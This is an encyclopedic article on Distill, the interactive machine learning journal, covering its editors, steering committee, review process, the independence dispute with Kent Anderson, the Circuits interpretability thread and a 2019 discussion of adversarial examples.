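# Distill, the machine learning journal (2016 to 2021): its editors, steering committee and editorial policy

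## What Distill was, who ran it and why they founded a journal

Distill was a free online scientific journal about machine learning that published articles from 2016 to 2021. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Like most scientific journals, Distill used peer review, in which outside experts assess an article before the editors decide whether to publish it. Its articles were web pages instead of PDFs, and many were interactive, so a reader could change a setting in a diagram and watch the result change.

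In *Distill*, a launch announcement on the blog of the start-up investor Y Combinator, Michael Nielsen (2017) described the ideal article as a single environment combining explanation, code, data and interactive graphics, where readers would alter a model, test a hypothesis and see the result at once. Gabriel Goh's "Why Momentum Really Works" came close to this. Momentum is a technique for training models in which each adjustment carries over part of the previous one, and Goh's diagrams let readers experiment with it directly. In a review of their first year, the journal's editors (Distill, 2018) wrote that building the diagrams had exposed gaps in Goh's own thinking. Some later articles also linked to notebooks, documents with live code that readers can run in a browser. By August 2018, more than 6,000 readers had opened one, about 3% of those who had viewed the articles with notebooks.

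Roughly a third of what Distill published was interpretability research, the study of what a neural network computes internally and why it gives its outputs. A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. "Activation Atlas", for instance, turned millions of internal responses of an image classifier into a map that readers could explore. The Circuits thread was a growing collection of short articles aimed at reverse-engineering a single network. The other articles ranged from a piece on hyperparameter tuning to an essay by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell on why AI safety needs social scientists. Distill's output was small for five years, with 30 entries in its article list, leaving out two notices from the editors and counting each thread once.

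### Chronology

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, both of Google Brain, Google's AI research group, founded Distill. Its first issue, in September 2016, carried their survey of attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on part of its input. Three more articles followed that year: a guide to t-SNE, a method for plotting complicated data in two dimensions; a study of the checkerboard patterns that spoil some computer-generated images; and a set of experiments with a network that generates handwriting. The editors later said the journal operated informally during these months.

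Distill formally launched on 20 March 2017. The announcement on Google's research blog, *Distill* (Carter and Olah, 2017), presented the journal as a collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research (Y Combinator's research arm) "and others". Those three backers published their own announcements the same day, promising only people for a steering committee and, from DeepMind and one of OpenAI's founders, money for a prize. Carter and Olah called Distill an independent organisation, which an outside critic soon disputed. The journal's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* describes its publisher, the Distill Working Group, as a group of machine learning researchers based mainly in San Francisco.

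By August 2018 the journal had published 12 papers and drawn over a million readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations, which the editors calculated would put Distill in the top 2% of indexed journals. They added that the comparison was somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes very few papers can more easily limit itself to ones that people cite.

On 2 July 2021 the editorial team announced, in Distill (2021), that they would take no new submissions for a year and might extend the break indefinitely. They did extend it. The break didn't apply to articles already under review, so two introductions to graph neural networks, which learn from data about connected things such as molecules or social networks, came out after the announcement. The last issue is dated September 2021.

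### Editors and advisers

Nielsen named only Olah and Carter as founding editors, and called them the key people behind the vision and the execution. Olah was a research scientist and Carter a software engineer. Distill's editors were unpaid volunteers who took responsibility for publication decisions in their own subject areas, on top of their ordinary jobs. Olah later led interpretability research at OpenAI and co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

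Arvind Satyanarayan, who came from data visualisation and human-computer interaction, joined them in 2018. The editors announced the appointment on 14 August and said that Satyanarayan would begin with articles where those fields meet machine learning. Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, had already dated the appointment to May in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), published in The Scholarly Kitchen in June, so the announcement must have come some time after Satyanarayan took up the post. Satyanarayan too was at Google Brain, and had co-written a Distill article on combining interpretability techniques two months before becoming an editor.

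Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam were probably also on the editorial team by July 2021, though the evidence is indirect. They drafted the hiatus announcement with Olah, and it is signed "Editorial Team". Tam is not an author of any article in the journal's list, which suggests that she worked on the announcement as a member of the team rather than as a contributor. The announcement doesn't give the three titles or dates of appointment. Ludwig Schubert has six articles or threads to his name in the list, more than almost anyone else, but authorship doesn't show that he held an editorial post.

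The steering committee consisted of senior researchers and designers who advised Distill but did not run it day to day. Three members announced their membership on launch day: Nielsen, a research fellow at YC Research; Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017, in *Distill*); and Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind (Mohamed and King, 2017, in *Distill*). Ian Goodfellow, best known for inventing generative adversarial networks (a method for producing realistic images), was almost certainly a fourth, since the editors said in 2018 that they had been finding independent editors through committee members and thanked him for his patience in helping.

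The evidence for two more members is second-hand. Two months after the launch, the data engineer Xavier Bruhiere named Mike Bostock and Amanda Cox as examples of committee members in Packt's *Google Distill* (2017). Bostock created d3.js, a standard tool for drawing data graphics on the web, and Cox was a data journalist at the New York Times. Both fit Carter and Olah's description of a committee drawn from user-interface design as well as machine learning. The committee may have had more than these six members.

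Carter and Olah wrote that the steering committee led the journal, whereas Nielsen wrote that it supported the two editors. What is known of its work fits Nielsen's version better. Its members helped to find acting editors, the outside researchers who handled a submission when Distill's own editors had a conflict of interest. By August 2018 such conflicts were so common that the editors wanted a procedure that didn't require them to "bug" the committee. On its submission page, Distill also invited anyone worried about plagiarism or misconduct to approach a committee member individually if that felt more comfortable than writing to the journal. The editors made the decisions on articles. They did not describe committee meetings or votes in either the 2018 update or the 2021 announcement, or explain whether the committee could appoint or remove an editor or had any say in the decision to stop.

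### The case for a journal

Olah and Carter founded Distill in response to what they called research debt, the burden a field accumulates when researchers publish results without explaining them well. Conference deadlines reward speed, and clarity is the easiest thing to sacrifice. An author who skips the explanation saves some time, but every reader then has to work it out. On the journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, they described the result as a severe drag on the whole community. They also argued that explanation is part of science, since scientists need notations, analogies and pictures to think about their results at all. On this view, a good diagram can lead to a discovery, and the gaps that Goh found while building one are a small example.

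Anyone with a website can publish a clear explanation, and Olah had been doing so for years. The founders wanted a journal so that this kind of work would earn academic credit. Research careers depend on publications, and existing journals and conferences could not carry interactive diagrams. Work that relied on them therefore did not count as a "real academic contribution", in Carter and Olah's phrase, and the people who made it had no access to the support that academics get for work that does count. Some wrote a conventional paper to stand in for what they had really made, but the founders objected that such proxy papers double the effort and split the readers' attention.

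A journal could supply the missing credit. Distill had peer review, a serial number, permanent identifiers for its articles and a place in Google Scholar, which many researchers use to find and count citations. To a hiring committee, a Distill article would look like any other publication. The editors refused work substantially similar to something formally published elsewhere, because they did not want people to regard a Distill article as the blog post that goes with the real paper. In 2021 they described the original idea as an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing. If this worked, researchers who wanted to make such articles could justify the time, and more articles would be published.

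The theory rests on two testable assumptions. The first is that universities and laboratories care enough about the venue for a journal to change their minds about an unusual piece of work. The second is that authors are held back mainly by the lack of a venue, rather than by a lack of time or design skill. By 2021 the editors no longer believed either, but in 2017 Olah had some personal reason to believe both.

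In Olah (2017), a farewell to the blog that had made Olah well known, Olah wrote that readers had opened its articles more than two million times and that some university courses used them. Olah still felt insecure, because explaining other people's discoveries, which was what Olah did best, seemed less important in research than making them. About a year before the launch the worry became acute, and the work began to feel "illegitimate in some way". Olah responded with the idea of research debt. If unexplained results slow a field down, then the field needs people who explain them, whom Olah called "research distillers". Olah had also found other people under the same pressure to spend their time elsewhere, and wanted them to have a visible career path instead of a gamble.

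Olah's experience only partly supports the founders' case. A large and grateful readership did not make his explanatory work feel respectable, as one would expect if recognition is what such work lacks. But his work also drew two million views and was used in university courses without a journal. Olah may simply have put unusual weight on outside approval. In a later interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he said that doing unusual things is much easier with a third party's validation, and recalled that the adults around him came round only once he had been given $100,000 to work on projects.

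Olah's second reason for leaving the blog was collaboration. A personal blog always gives most of the credit to its owner, and a company's blog shuts out collaborators from elsewhere and tends to play down individuals. A journal lists the authors and their affiliations at the top without favoring any of them. The preprint server arXiv, where most machine learning researchers post their papers, is neutral in the same way, but as the editors pointed out in 2021, it accepted only PDFs. So a group from two institutions with an interactive article had nowhere neutral to publish it. Of the 30 entries in Distill's list, 26 have more than one author, and the editors wrote that the authors often came from several institutions.

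Olah's remaining reason was to get some distance from the blog. Most of its articles had taken between 50 and 200 hours to write, and their reputation made it hard to post anything less finished. Olah also wanted to write about other subjects, such as animal welfare, but thought it a kind of abuse to use an audience that had come for deep learning. Moving the technical articles to a journal would free the blog for everything else. The articles would still take as long to write, and Distill warned prospective authors on its submission page that theirs would often take more than 100 hours.

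### The Distill Prize

To help win recognition for explanatory work, the founders launched the Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning alongside the journal, with an initial endowment of $125,000. The money came from Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the Google engineer Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that also administered the prize. Olah and Open Philanthropy each gave $25,000. Each award was to be $10,000, so the endowment would have paid for twelve.

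According to Distill's prize page, the prize committee would make awards every year from 2018 for work done before 1 January, and would aim to decide by the end of February. The number of awards would depend on how much outstanding work there was. Nobody could nominate themselves. Work published anywhere was eligible, with no preference for articles in the journal. The prize was legally separate from the journal, which neither funded nor awarded it. Anderson misread this in 2018, taking the prize to be for the best papers in Distill, with the journal's advisers as judges. He wondered how that could work when so many of the authors were also editors.

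Open Philanthropy explained its March 2017 grant on its grant page, *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*. Its staff hoped the prize would encourage a culture of fully understanding how machine learning systems work, which they expected to reduce undesirable side effects. They also wanted to meet researchers who write clearly, because they thought such people might be more open to thinking clearly about the risks of advanced AI. They saw better interpretability as a possible benefit, but not a major consideration. They estimated a 60% chance that the prize would run just as well without their money, a 30% chance that it would run less well, and a 10% chance that it would not happen at all.

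The prize's first round drew 59 submissions, including lecture series many hours long, which the organisers had not expected and had no good way of judging. In August 2018, more than five months after the target date, the editors reported that there was still no winner. They partly blamed their own perfectionism and set a new target of Thanksgiving that year. Their apology suggests that the prize was less separate from the journal in practice than on paper, since the journal's editors wrote of "our evaluation" and promised to be quicker. It is unclear whether anyone ever received an award. The journal's home page still advertises $10,000 prizes, along with a notice of the indefinite hiatus.

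## How Distill reviewed articles, and the dispute over its independence

Distill's editors ran peer review much as programmers run a software project. Authors built an article as a web page from the journal's template and kept it on the code-sharing site GitHub in a repository, a folder that records every change. To submit the article, they gave reviewers access to the repository and emailed the editors. They could keep the repository private during the review. Distill's software turned each new draft into a working, password-protected web page, so authors could show colleagues the latest version and collect comments early.

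By the estimates on Distill's submission page, an editor took about one to four weeks to decide whether an article looked like a fit. If it did, the editor chose outside reviewers, and peer review took roughly another one to three months. The editors warned that the real times depended heavily on how quickly authors responded. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, a blog post about publishing a Distill article of the same name, Greydanus (2020) advised authors to allow about twice as long for both writing and review as they would for a conference paper.

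Editors and reviewers discussed articles in GitHub issues, the comment threads that programmers use to report bugs. When the editors published an article, they made its repository public, including the reviews, and moved it to the journal's own account to preserve it. Readers of Goh's momentum article, for example, could see its early drafts, the exchange with the reviewers and the later corrections. If an article was not published, its authors decided whether to share the reviews. Even Kent Anderson, the journal's harshest critic, called the process an "intriguing way to conduct peer review".

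Review then continued for as long as anyone wanted to comment. Any reader could open a new issue, and if the authors left a serious one unanswered, the journal could display it in the article's margin. Distill's editors reported in their review of the first year that, by August 2018, readers had sent in typo fixes and more thorough edits and had started discussions with authors.

### What the editors would publish

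Distill accepted research, exposition (such as tutorials and reviews), non-technical commentary, and "artifacts" such as datasets and tools. Anyone planning a commentary or an artifact had to talk to the editors first. Articles had no word limit, though the editors warned that it was easy to ramble. The editors could also publish editorials and invited pieces without peer review, as long as they marked them clearly.

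The rule against duplicate publication was strict only about formal publication. The editors were merely "cautious" about work that authors had already posted informally.

Distill judged submissions on three criteria: whether they advanced the research community's dialogue, communicated outstandingly well, and had scientific integrity. An article could meet the first without new results, for example by giving a new perspective on known ones. Greydanus thought this filled a gap, because it was hard to publish a deep learning paper without a table showing that its method beat the others, while Distill cared more about what a model was doing and why.

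The Distill reviewer worksheet turned the criteria into 11 questions, each scored from 1 to 5. Only one was about the significance of the contribution, which reviewers were to judge relative to the article's length. Five covered communication: structure, prose, diagram style, how much the diagrams helped a reader to think, and readability given the difficulty of the topic. The other five covered integrity, including how easily someone could replicate or falsify the results and whether a lay person would understand the limitations. Conjecture was welcome if authors labelled it as such. Unlike most journals, Distill asked reviewers for as many scores on communication as on scientific soundness. The worksheet had no pass mark and no formula for combining the scores, so the decision was left to the editors' judgement.

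### Mentorship and the 2018 reform

At the launch, Nielsen wrote that Olah and Carter were committed to helping authors with their explanations and their visual and interactive elements. Most researchers lacked the design skills for a Distill article, so the editors helped with diagrams, writing and structure before deciding whether to publish. In 2018 they said this unpaid work could take 20 to 80 hours per article.

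Distill had published 12 papers by then. At 20 to 80 hours each, they would have taken a team of two or three between 240 and 960 hours in total, or six to 24 full working weeks. This is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. Eight of the 12 had an editor among the authors, and an editor working on their own article isn't mentoring anyone. Counting only the other four gives 80 to 320 hours. But neither range includes rejected submissions, and the editors wrote that they had often volunteered tens of hours per *submitted* article. They didn't report how many submissions they received, so the true total could be well above 960 hours.

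Mentoring took many hours, and the editor who had mentored an author also had to decide whether to publish the article. The editors described these dual roles as "paralyzing". An editor who has spent 60 hours on someone's diagrams can hardly judge them as a new reader would, and rejecting the article means discarding the editor's own work as well as the author's. In 2021 Distill's editorial team added that the help often came too late, because authors had already settled an article's foundations before submitting it. As a result, some authors got a slow and indecisive review.

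On 14 August 2018 the editors changed the policy. They dropped mentorship and said they would consider only complete submissions and evaluate them as they stood. They also set out procedures for choosing acting editors. Articles already in the queue stayed under the old rules by default. The editors were already revising their review process when Anderson published his criticism two months earlier. He mentioned in it that they had posted a draft of the reviewer worksheet three weeks before that and asked for comments.

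The editors went on mentoring authors after the reform. Greydanus, whose article came out after it, recalled that the editors "spent a lot of time" teaching the skills and ways of thinking the article needed, though Greydanus may have submitted it before August 2018, under the old rules. The clearer evidence is from 2021, when the editors wrote that they had reduced their help over the years but that every article still took significant work. They had removed mentorship from the written policy but had not found a way to publish the articles they wanted without it.

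Mentorship also helped produce the articles by editors that critics objected to. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered them co-authorship, which would have been fair credit for the work but would have disqualified them from deciding on the article. Greydanus's article may be an example, since Olah is its second author, although Greydanus didn't explain how Olah became a co-author.

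### Acting editors

Distill's rules barred editors from taking part in the review of any article they had written or could not be objective about. They had to hand it to an acting editor from the relevant field who was "at arm's length to the authors", and name that person publicly if the article was published.

The arrangement was in use well before the reform. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thanked Ian Goodfellow for handling the review and wrote that they could not have published the article without him. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues thanked Justin Gilmer for doing the same. After the reform, Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues thanked Phillip Isola in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). Each article had three reviewers, and six of the nine stayed anonymous.

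So the editors did not simply approve their own work. It is harder to establish how independent the acting editors were. Goodfellow was almost certainly on Distill's steering committee. He and Olah also shared credit with 38 others on a 2016 paper about TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, which *Feature Visualization* lists among its references. That is weak evidence of a close working relationship, but Goodfellow did have ties to the journal and its founder. The acknowledgments name Gilmer and Isola without mentioning their employers or past collaborations, so a reader would have to look up whether they were independent.

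The reform may even have made the choice of acting editor slightly less independent. Previously the editors had gone through the steering committee. Under the new policy they selected the acting editor themselves, which was quicker but let editors with a conflict of interest choose who would judge their article. An editor with no stake in the article could have made the choice, but the policy did not require that, and the team was so small that there may have been nobody suitable. For example, Olah and Carter co-wrote the activation atlas article, and its authors thanked Satyanarayan for feedback on it.

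### Anderson's case against the journal

Anderson, a former publisher of Science, published the most detailed outside criticism of Distill in June 2018 in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. He argued that publishing must be independent of the source of the research so that someone disinterested can evaluate it, and that Distill was not independent in this way.

Much of his evidence was a count of who had written for Distill. The journal had published ten pieces, only one of them in 2018. By his count, 21 of its 26 authors worked for Google, 16 of them at Google Brain alongside the editors. One of the other five was Nielsen, who advised the journal. He wrote that 12 of the 26 had been editors of Distill.

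Anderson also could not work out who owned the journal. Carter and Olah had called it an independent organisation, but he knew of no tax registration or similar filing for Distill or for the Distill Working Group, its stated publisher. Google owned the web domain. He thought the name "working group" implied a unit inside a larger body, most likely Google. He emailed the editors and one adviser to ask why they had founded the journal, and none of them replied. He was tempted to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal", though he conceded it had interesting elements.

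In the comments, a reader pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs had published house journals for years. Anderson answered that those journals carried the company's name. He suspected that Google was keeping its name off Distill to preserve its legal status as a platform, since publishers face more liability for what they print. This part of his case is guesswork, because he offered no evidence of Google's motives. Google also announced Distill on its own research blog, which would be odd if it wanted to hide the connection.

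### Checking the figures

Anderson's most damaging figure, that editors made up "nearly 50%" of the authors on Distill's first ten articles, is a miscount. He counted each editor once for every article they had co-written, which was six for Olah, five for Carter and one for Satyanarayan, and so got 12 editors instead of three. Distill's article list shows 28 author credits on those articles, shared among 15 people, so editors made up a fifth of the authors. The same double counting inflates his Google figure, because the three editors account for 12 of the 16 credits he assigned to Google Brain.

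In the corrected figures, seven of the ten pieces had at least one of the three editors as an author. This is a better measure of Anderson's concern than the one he used, and it reflects worse on Distill. Satyanarayan was not yet an editor when his March 2018 article appeared, but the count is unaffected because Olah and Carter were also authors of it.

The proportion later fell. Of the next 20 entries, counting each thread once, six had Olah, Carter or Satyanarayan among the authors. That makes 13 out of 30 over the journal's life, or 14 if Greydanus was already an editor when the thread on self-organising systems began. In 2021 the editors described editor articles, which made up more than two-fifths of the total, as "a non-trivial fraction" of what they had published.

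Anderson's other inferences did not hold up well. He said the journal was losing momentum and took the editors' silence as a possible sign that they had lost interest, but Distill later published twice as many pieces as it had until then. Its list of issues, one for each month with a new publication, shows three for 2018, six for 2019 and ten for 2020. He had also misread the rules of the Distill Prize.

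### What the replies answer

The Canadian writer Stephen Downes replied to Anderson on his own blog. He called The Scholarly Kitchen largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies, and argued that researchers already took Distill seriously without the editorial board and management layer that Anderson recommended. He wrote that scholarly publishers were the ones who needed to adapt. Distill's million readers and its citation figures suggest that he was right about its standing, but a popular and well-cited journal can still favour its editors' friends. Downes did not discuss who owned Distill or who decided on its editors' articles, and a bias towards publishers at The Scholarly Kitchen would not show that Anderson's criticism was mistaken.

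Distill's conflict-of-interest rules are a better answer, at least to the charge that the editors were judging their own work. When Anderson wrote, two of the articles he counted already named an outside researcher who had handled the review, but he did not mention either. To show that the process was a sham, he would have needed to examine those reviews and find them too lenient, and he did not attempt this.

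The rules did much less to address conflicts of interest within Google. Distill's editors had to disclose their relationships with authors, but they had to step aside only if they had written the article or could not be objective about it. An editor at Google Brain could therefore handle a colleague's paper. Liu, AlShebli and Rahwan (2023), in *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective*, treat a shared employer, like a recent collaboration, as a potential conflict in its own right, and note that some journals require editors to withdraw in such cases. Distill's written rules were looser than those journals' rules, but after analysing half a million papers from six publishers, the researchers concluded that existing policies don't work.

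The heavy Google presence also fits poorly with Olah's argument that Distill would be neutral ground for authors from different institutions. In June 2018 that was still largely a hope. His claim became more plausible as other authors arrived and Olah left Google for OpenAI, because a Google house journal would not normally continue under an editor who had moved to a competitor.

In Distill's 2021 announcement, the editors defended publishing articles by the journal's own editors. They argued that very few people had both the skills and the enthusiasm to make interactive research articles, and that the editors were naturally among them. Some had written for Distill before joining the team. An editor at arm's length decided on each of these articles, and the team had held back several that it thought valuable to readers, to avoid looking corrupt. The editors suspected that for every critic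 there were many happy readers who never wrote in.

The scarcity argument is convincing for the early years, when hardly anyone outside the founders' circle was making such articles. It is weaker for the later years, because 14 of the last 20 entries came from authors other than Olah, Carter and Satyanarayan. The evidence for the remark about silent readers is traffic and informal compliments, which show that people liked the articles, but Anderson had not denied that. The editors did not name the withheld articles, so nobody outside the team can tell how much readers lost. Holding them back may have shown good faith, but it was a poor remedy for bias. If the acting editors were independent, the team was suppressing good work for the sake of appearances, and if they were not, publishing fewer articles by editors would not have made the review of the others any fairer.

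None of these replies deals with ownership, and the editors never identified a company, charity or university that was legally responsible for the journal. One of Anderson's commenters showed why this can matter by describing an attempt to help an author with a plagiarism complaint against another technology company's journal. That journal had apparently closed, and nobody at the company would look into the complaint. Distill, unlike that journal, told people where to take such complaints. But its editors were volunteers, and a complainant they ignored would have had no institution to turn to.

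A small journal can settle questions about its independence in a paragraph. The Alignment Journal, which began inviting submissions on AI alignment in 2026, names its non-profit sponsor and the funds that pay for it, and allows for an adviser to act as ombudsman and hear complaints against its editors. Distill's editors could have published something similar with almost no effort, even if they had to say that Google paid their salaries and owned the domain but had no say in what they accepted.

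## How the Circuits thread was run

Distill's editors relaxed these review rules for threads, an experimental format for short articles on one narrow topic. The first thread, Circuits, investigated whether people could understand the image classifier InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to work through. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by weights and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, the neuron passes it on, or "fires."

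*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the thread's opening essay, proposed studying the network through its features and circuits. A feature is a number that one layer computes from the input, either the output of a single neuron or a weighted combination of several. A circuit is a group of connected features and the weights that link them. The essay claimed that features are the basic units of a neural network and that people can understand them, that people can also understand the circuits connecting them, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks, which it called universality.

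They described all three as speculative and compared them to the three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, but the third "turned out to be horribly wrong".

### The curve detectors

The thread's most thorough example was a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each one fires at curves in a particular orientation, and together they cover every orientation. These curve detectors emerged, without anyone designing them, as the model learned to sort photographs into categories.

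Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. The images they generated by computer to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible showed curves. The photographs and drawings that made the neuron fire most strongly also contained curves. As they rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped firing and the next in the family started.

For *Curve Detectors* (2020), by Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. Clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. The paper attributes the rest to misfires and to faint curves that Cammarata missed because hours of looking at curves had left him seeing afterimages. Visualising what had excited the neuron often revealed a subtle curve, which gives this explanation some support.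 But Cammarata was also one of the people proposing the theory, and an independent labeller would have made the 55% more convincing.

The remaining three arguments come from the weights. A curve detector gets much of its input from cruder curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights connecting a crude detector to a full one of the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, with the strong positive weights along an arc. So the full detector fires when small pieces of curve line up to make a larger one. Crude detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so they suppress the full detector.

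Olah tested this reading by rebuilding the algorithm from scratch. He wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, using only the team's understanding of how curve detection worked. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues compared the handmade neurons with the originals on drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, and found that both responded in much the same way. This is the best evidence in the thread, because a network built on a mistaken reading would probably have behaved differently. It doesn't rule out that the original neurons have a rare second function, and the authors acknowledged that they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights.

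The evidence for the other claims was patchier. Some neurons in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One fires at cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. The authors suspected that networks store features this way to save neurons, and called the arrangement superposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic's later Transformer Circuits Thread, still attributes the two main difficulties in reading weights directly to superposition.

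Olah and colleagues wrote that they had only anecdotal evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known image classifiers but had not compared them rigorously. They later planned three articles on curves, the last of which would compare models. Only the first two appear in the thread's list of articles.

### Who decided what went in

Circuits research suited neither a conference nor Distill's ordinary process. The natural subject for an article was one small family of neurons, and the researchers who studied curve-detecting neurons said they had worried that ten neurons were too few for a paper. In August 2018 Distill's editors had already said they wanted more short articles on narrow topics. They also feared that their high standards discouraged authors from sharing early results, but had no solution yet.

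Distill invited short articles on circuits for the thread, to appear alongside critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. The editors compared the format to Twitter threads, workshops and essay collections. They told readers to treat the contents as early, exploratory research. Anyone could join the discussion in an open channel on Distill's Slack, and newcomers could ask there for a small project to work on.

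People also proposed articles in the channel. Authors who had already published in the thread decided whether to include them, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if those authors disagreed. In ordinary review, an editor made the decision with advice from outside reviewers.

This difference mattered a great deal for Circuits because Olah and Carter, the journal's founding editors, both co-wrote the first article. The ordinary rules would have required an acting editor to handle any later article they wrote, but the thread's rule gave them, as co-authors of the first, a say in which articles followed, including their own. The rule required an independent decision only when insiders disagreed, although outside review is most useful when a close team agrees.

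The editors could defend this under their existing policy, which let them publish invited work without peer review if they marked it clearly. Each thread article carries a notice describing the format as experimental, but Distill's suggested reference for *Curve Circuits* omits it. The reference gives the journal's name and the year, as it would for a fully reviewed article, so a hiring committee reading a list of publications could not tell the two apart. This was risky for a journal whose founders wanted unusual work to earn academic credit.

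It is harder to say how much time the authors saved. They published nine articles in 13 months, whereas Distill had taken almost two years to publish its first 12 papers. But the research was slow. The team expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. *Zoom In* described another family, the high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other. This helps the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background. The team didn't publish the full article on these detectors until 2021.

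The bigger gain was probably that authors could publish in instalments. The researchers studying curve-detecting neurons started writing one long paper, then split it up. Readers could read about the neurons' behaviour in 2020 without waiting for the article on their wiring, which came out in January 2021.

### Who took part

The thread ran from *Zoom In* in March 2020 to *Weight Banding*, by Petrov, Voss, Schubert and colleagues, on 8 April 2021. *Weight Banding* describes horizontal stripes in the final layer of many image classifiers, so regular that the researchers first took them for a bug. The other articles included a catalogue of the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers and a study of how neurons form groups when a layer has separate branches.

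The collective citation for the thread names nine people, of whom only Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim came from outside OpenAI. Six people wrote *Zoom In*, and all of them worked at OpenAI. Egan and Lim co-wrote *Visualizing Weights* (2021) with Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues. It presents techniques for displaying a network's weights so that people can interpret them. No group from outside OpenAI published its own article in the thread.

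*Zoom In* praised Stefan Sietzen, an outsider who belonged to the Slack channel, for taking many of its ideas further, and looked forward to seeing his work in future articles in the thread. Sietzen gave feedback on both curve articles, but his name isn't in the collective citation.

At least two of the nine people, Olah and Carter, were Distill editors. Cammarata was probably a third by July 2021, and Schubert had helped Olah organise an editorial experiment in 2019. Olah was an author of at least six of the nine articles. Of the three people who were certainly editors, only Satyanarayan had not written for the thread and so could have settled a disagreement, though he had commented on a draft of *Zoom In*. There is no sign that anyone ever asked an editor to settle one.

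The critical commentary never appeared. The thread's list contains nine articles and no comments, although its page still describes commentary as forthcoming. A lack of readers was not the reason, since the Slack channel had more than 300 members when *Curve Detectors* came out and more than 600 by January 2021.

The Circuits team thanked Brice Menard for careful criticism of *Zoom In*, and several neuroscientists for pointing out weaknesses in the team's methods. In 2019 Brian Wandell had criticised the team for not using tuning curves, which are graphs of how strongly a neuron responds as a stimulus changes, and had stressed the importance of families of neurons. The team used both in *Curve Detectors*, and thought the advice had made their work much stronger. Informal review like this can be as demanding as a journal's, but the team chose whom to listen to, and readers could see only the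 thanks, so they could not check whether Wandell was satisfied in the end.

### The second thread

Distill planned to try two threads and then reassess, admitting that the format might be terrible. On 27 August 2020 it opened the second, *Thread: Differentiable Self-organizing Systems*, with the same selection rule and its own Slack channel. The thread was about training many simple units to achieve something together when each follows only local rules, as cells do when they build a body. It started from *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020), published six months earlier, in which a grid of simulated cells learned to grow a picture from a single cell and to repair it after damage. In *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (2020), cells arranged in the shape of a handwritten digit learned to agree on which digit they formed, and in *Self-Organising Textures*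 (2021) they learned to produce visual patterns. ML Anthology's bibliography *Distill 2021* also lists a later article by the original four authors on adversarial reprogramming of such systems.

This thread's participants were a little more mixed than those of Circuits. Three of the five worked at Google, Michael Levin was at Tufts University, and the fifth was Greydanus. As with Circuits, a small group wrote the articles, and the thread's page lists no commentary, though the editors had promised some for both threads. The editors also didn't publish their reassessment. When Distill stopped taking submissions in 2021, they let both threads go on adding articles, without judging whether the format had worked.

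### The 2019 discussion

Seven months before Circuits began, Distill published criticism by outside researchers of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", a paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier get it wrong. Many researchers regarded such errors as a defect in the classifier. The MIT group argued that the alterations often exploit patterns that do help to identify objects, even though people can't see them.

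"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a main experiment in which researchers altered photographs until a classifier mistook them for something else, such as a dog for a cat. They labeled each image with the classifier's mistaken answer and trained a new model on thousands of these images. The labels look wrong to a person, yet the new model did well on ordinary photographs. The alterations must therefore carry real information about what cats look like to a classifier.

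*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) contains six comments on that paper and the original authors' replies. Ferenc Huszár, who discussed papers on his own blog, had suggested the format. Olah edited the comments and ran the discussion, and Schubert assembled it for publication. They invited some researchers because they were already studying the results and others for their expertise. Some commenters spent weeks repeating the experiments and running new ones.

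Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, doubted the result at first, but each reproduced it independently and then looked for its limits. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh asked whether the new model was just picking up faint traces of ordinary, visible features. In one version of the experiment, he found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the model's 88% accuracy. In a second version, which the MIT group had designed to exclude this explanation, he found no evidence of it.

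Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples are bugs by constructing ones that taught a new model nothing useful about real images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues at MIT agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They wrote that they had never meant to claim otherwise, and promised to make the point explicit in their paper, whose title could mislead readers.

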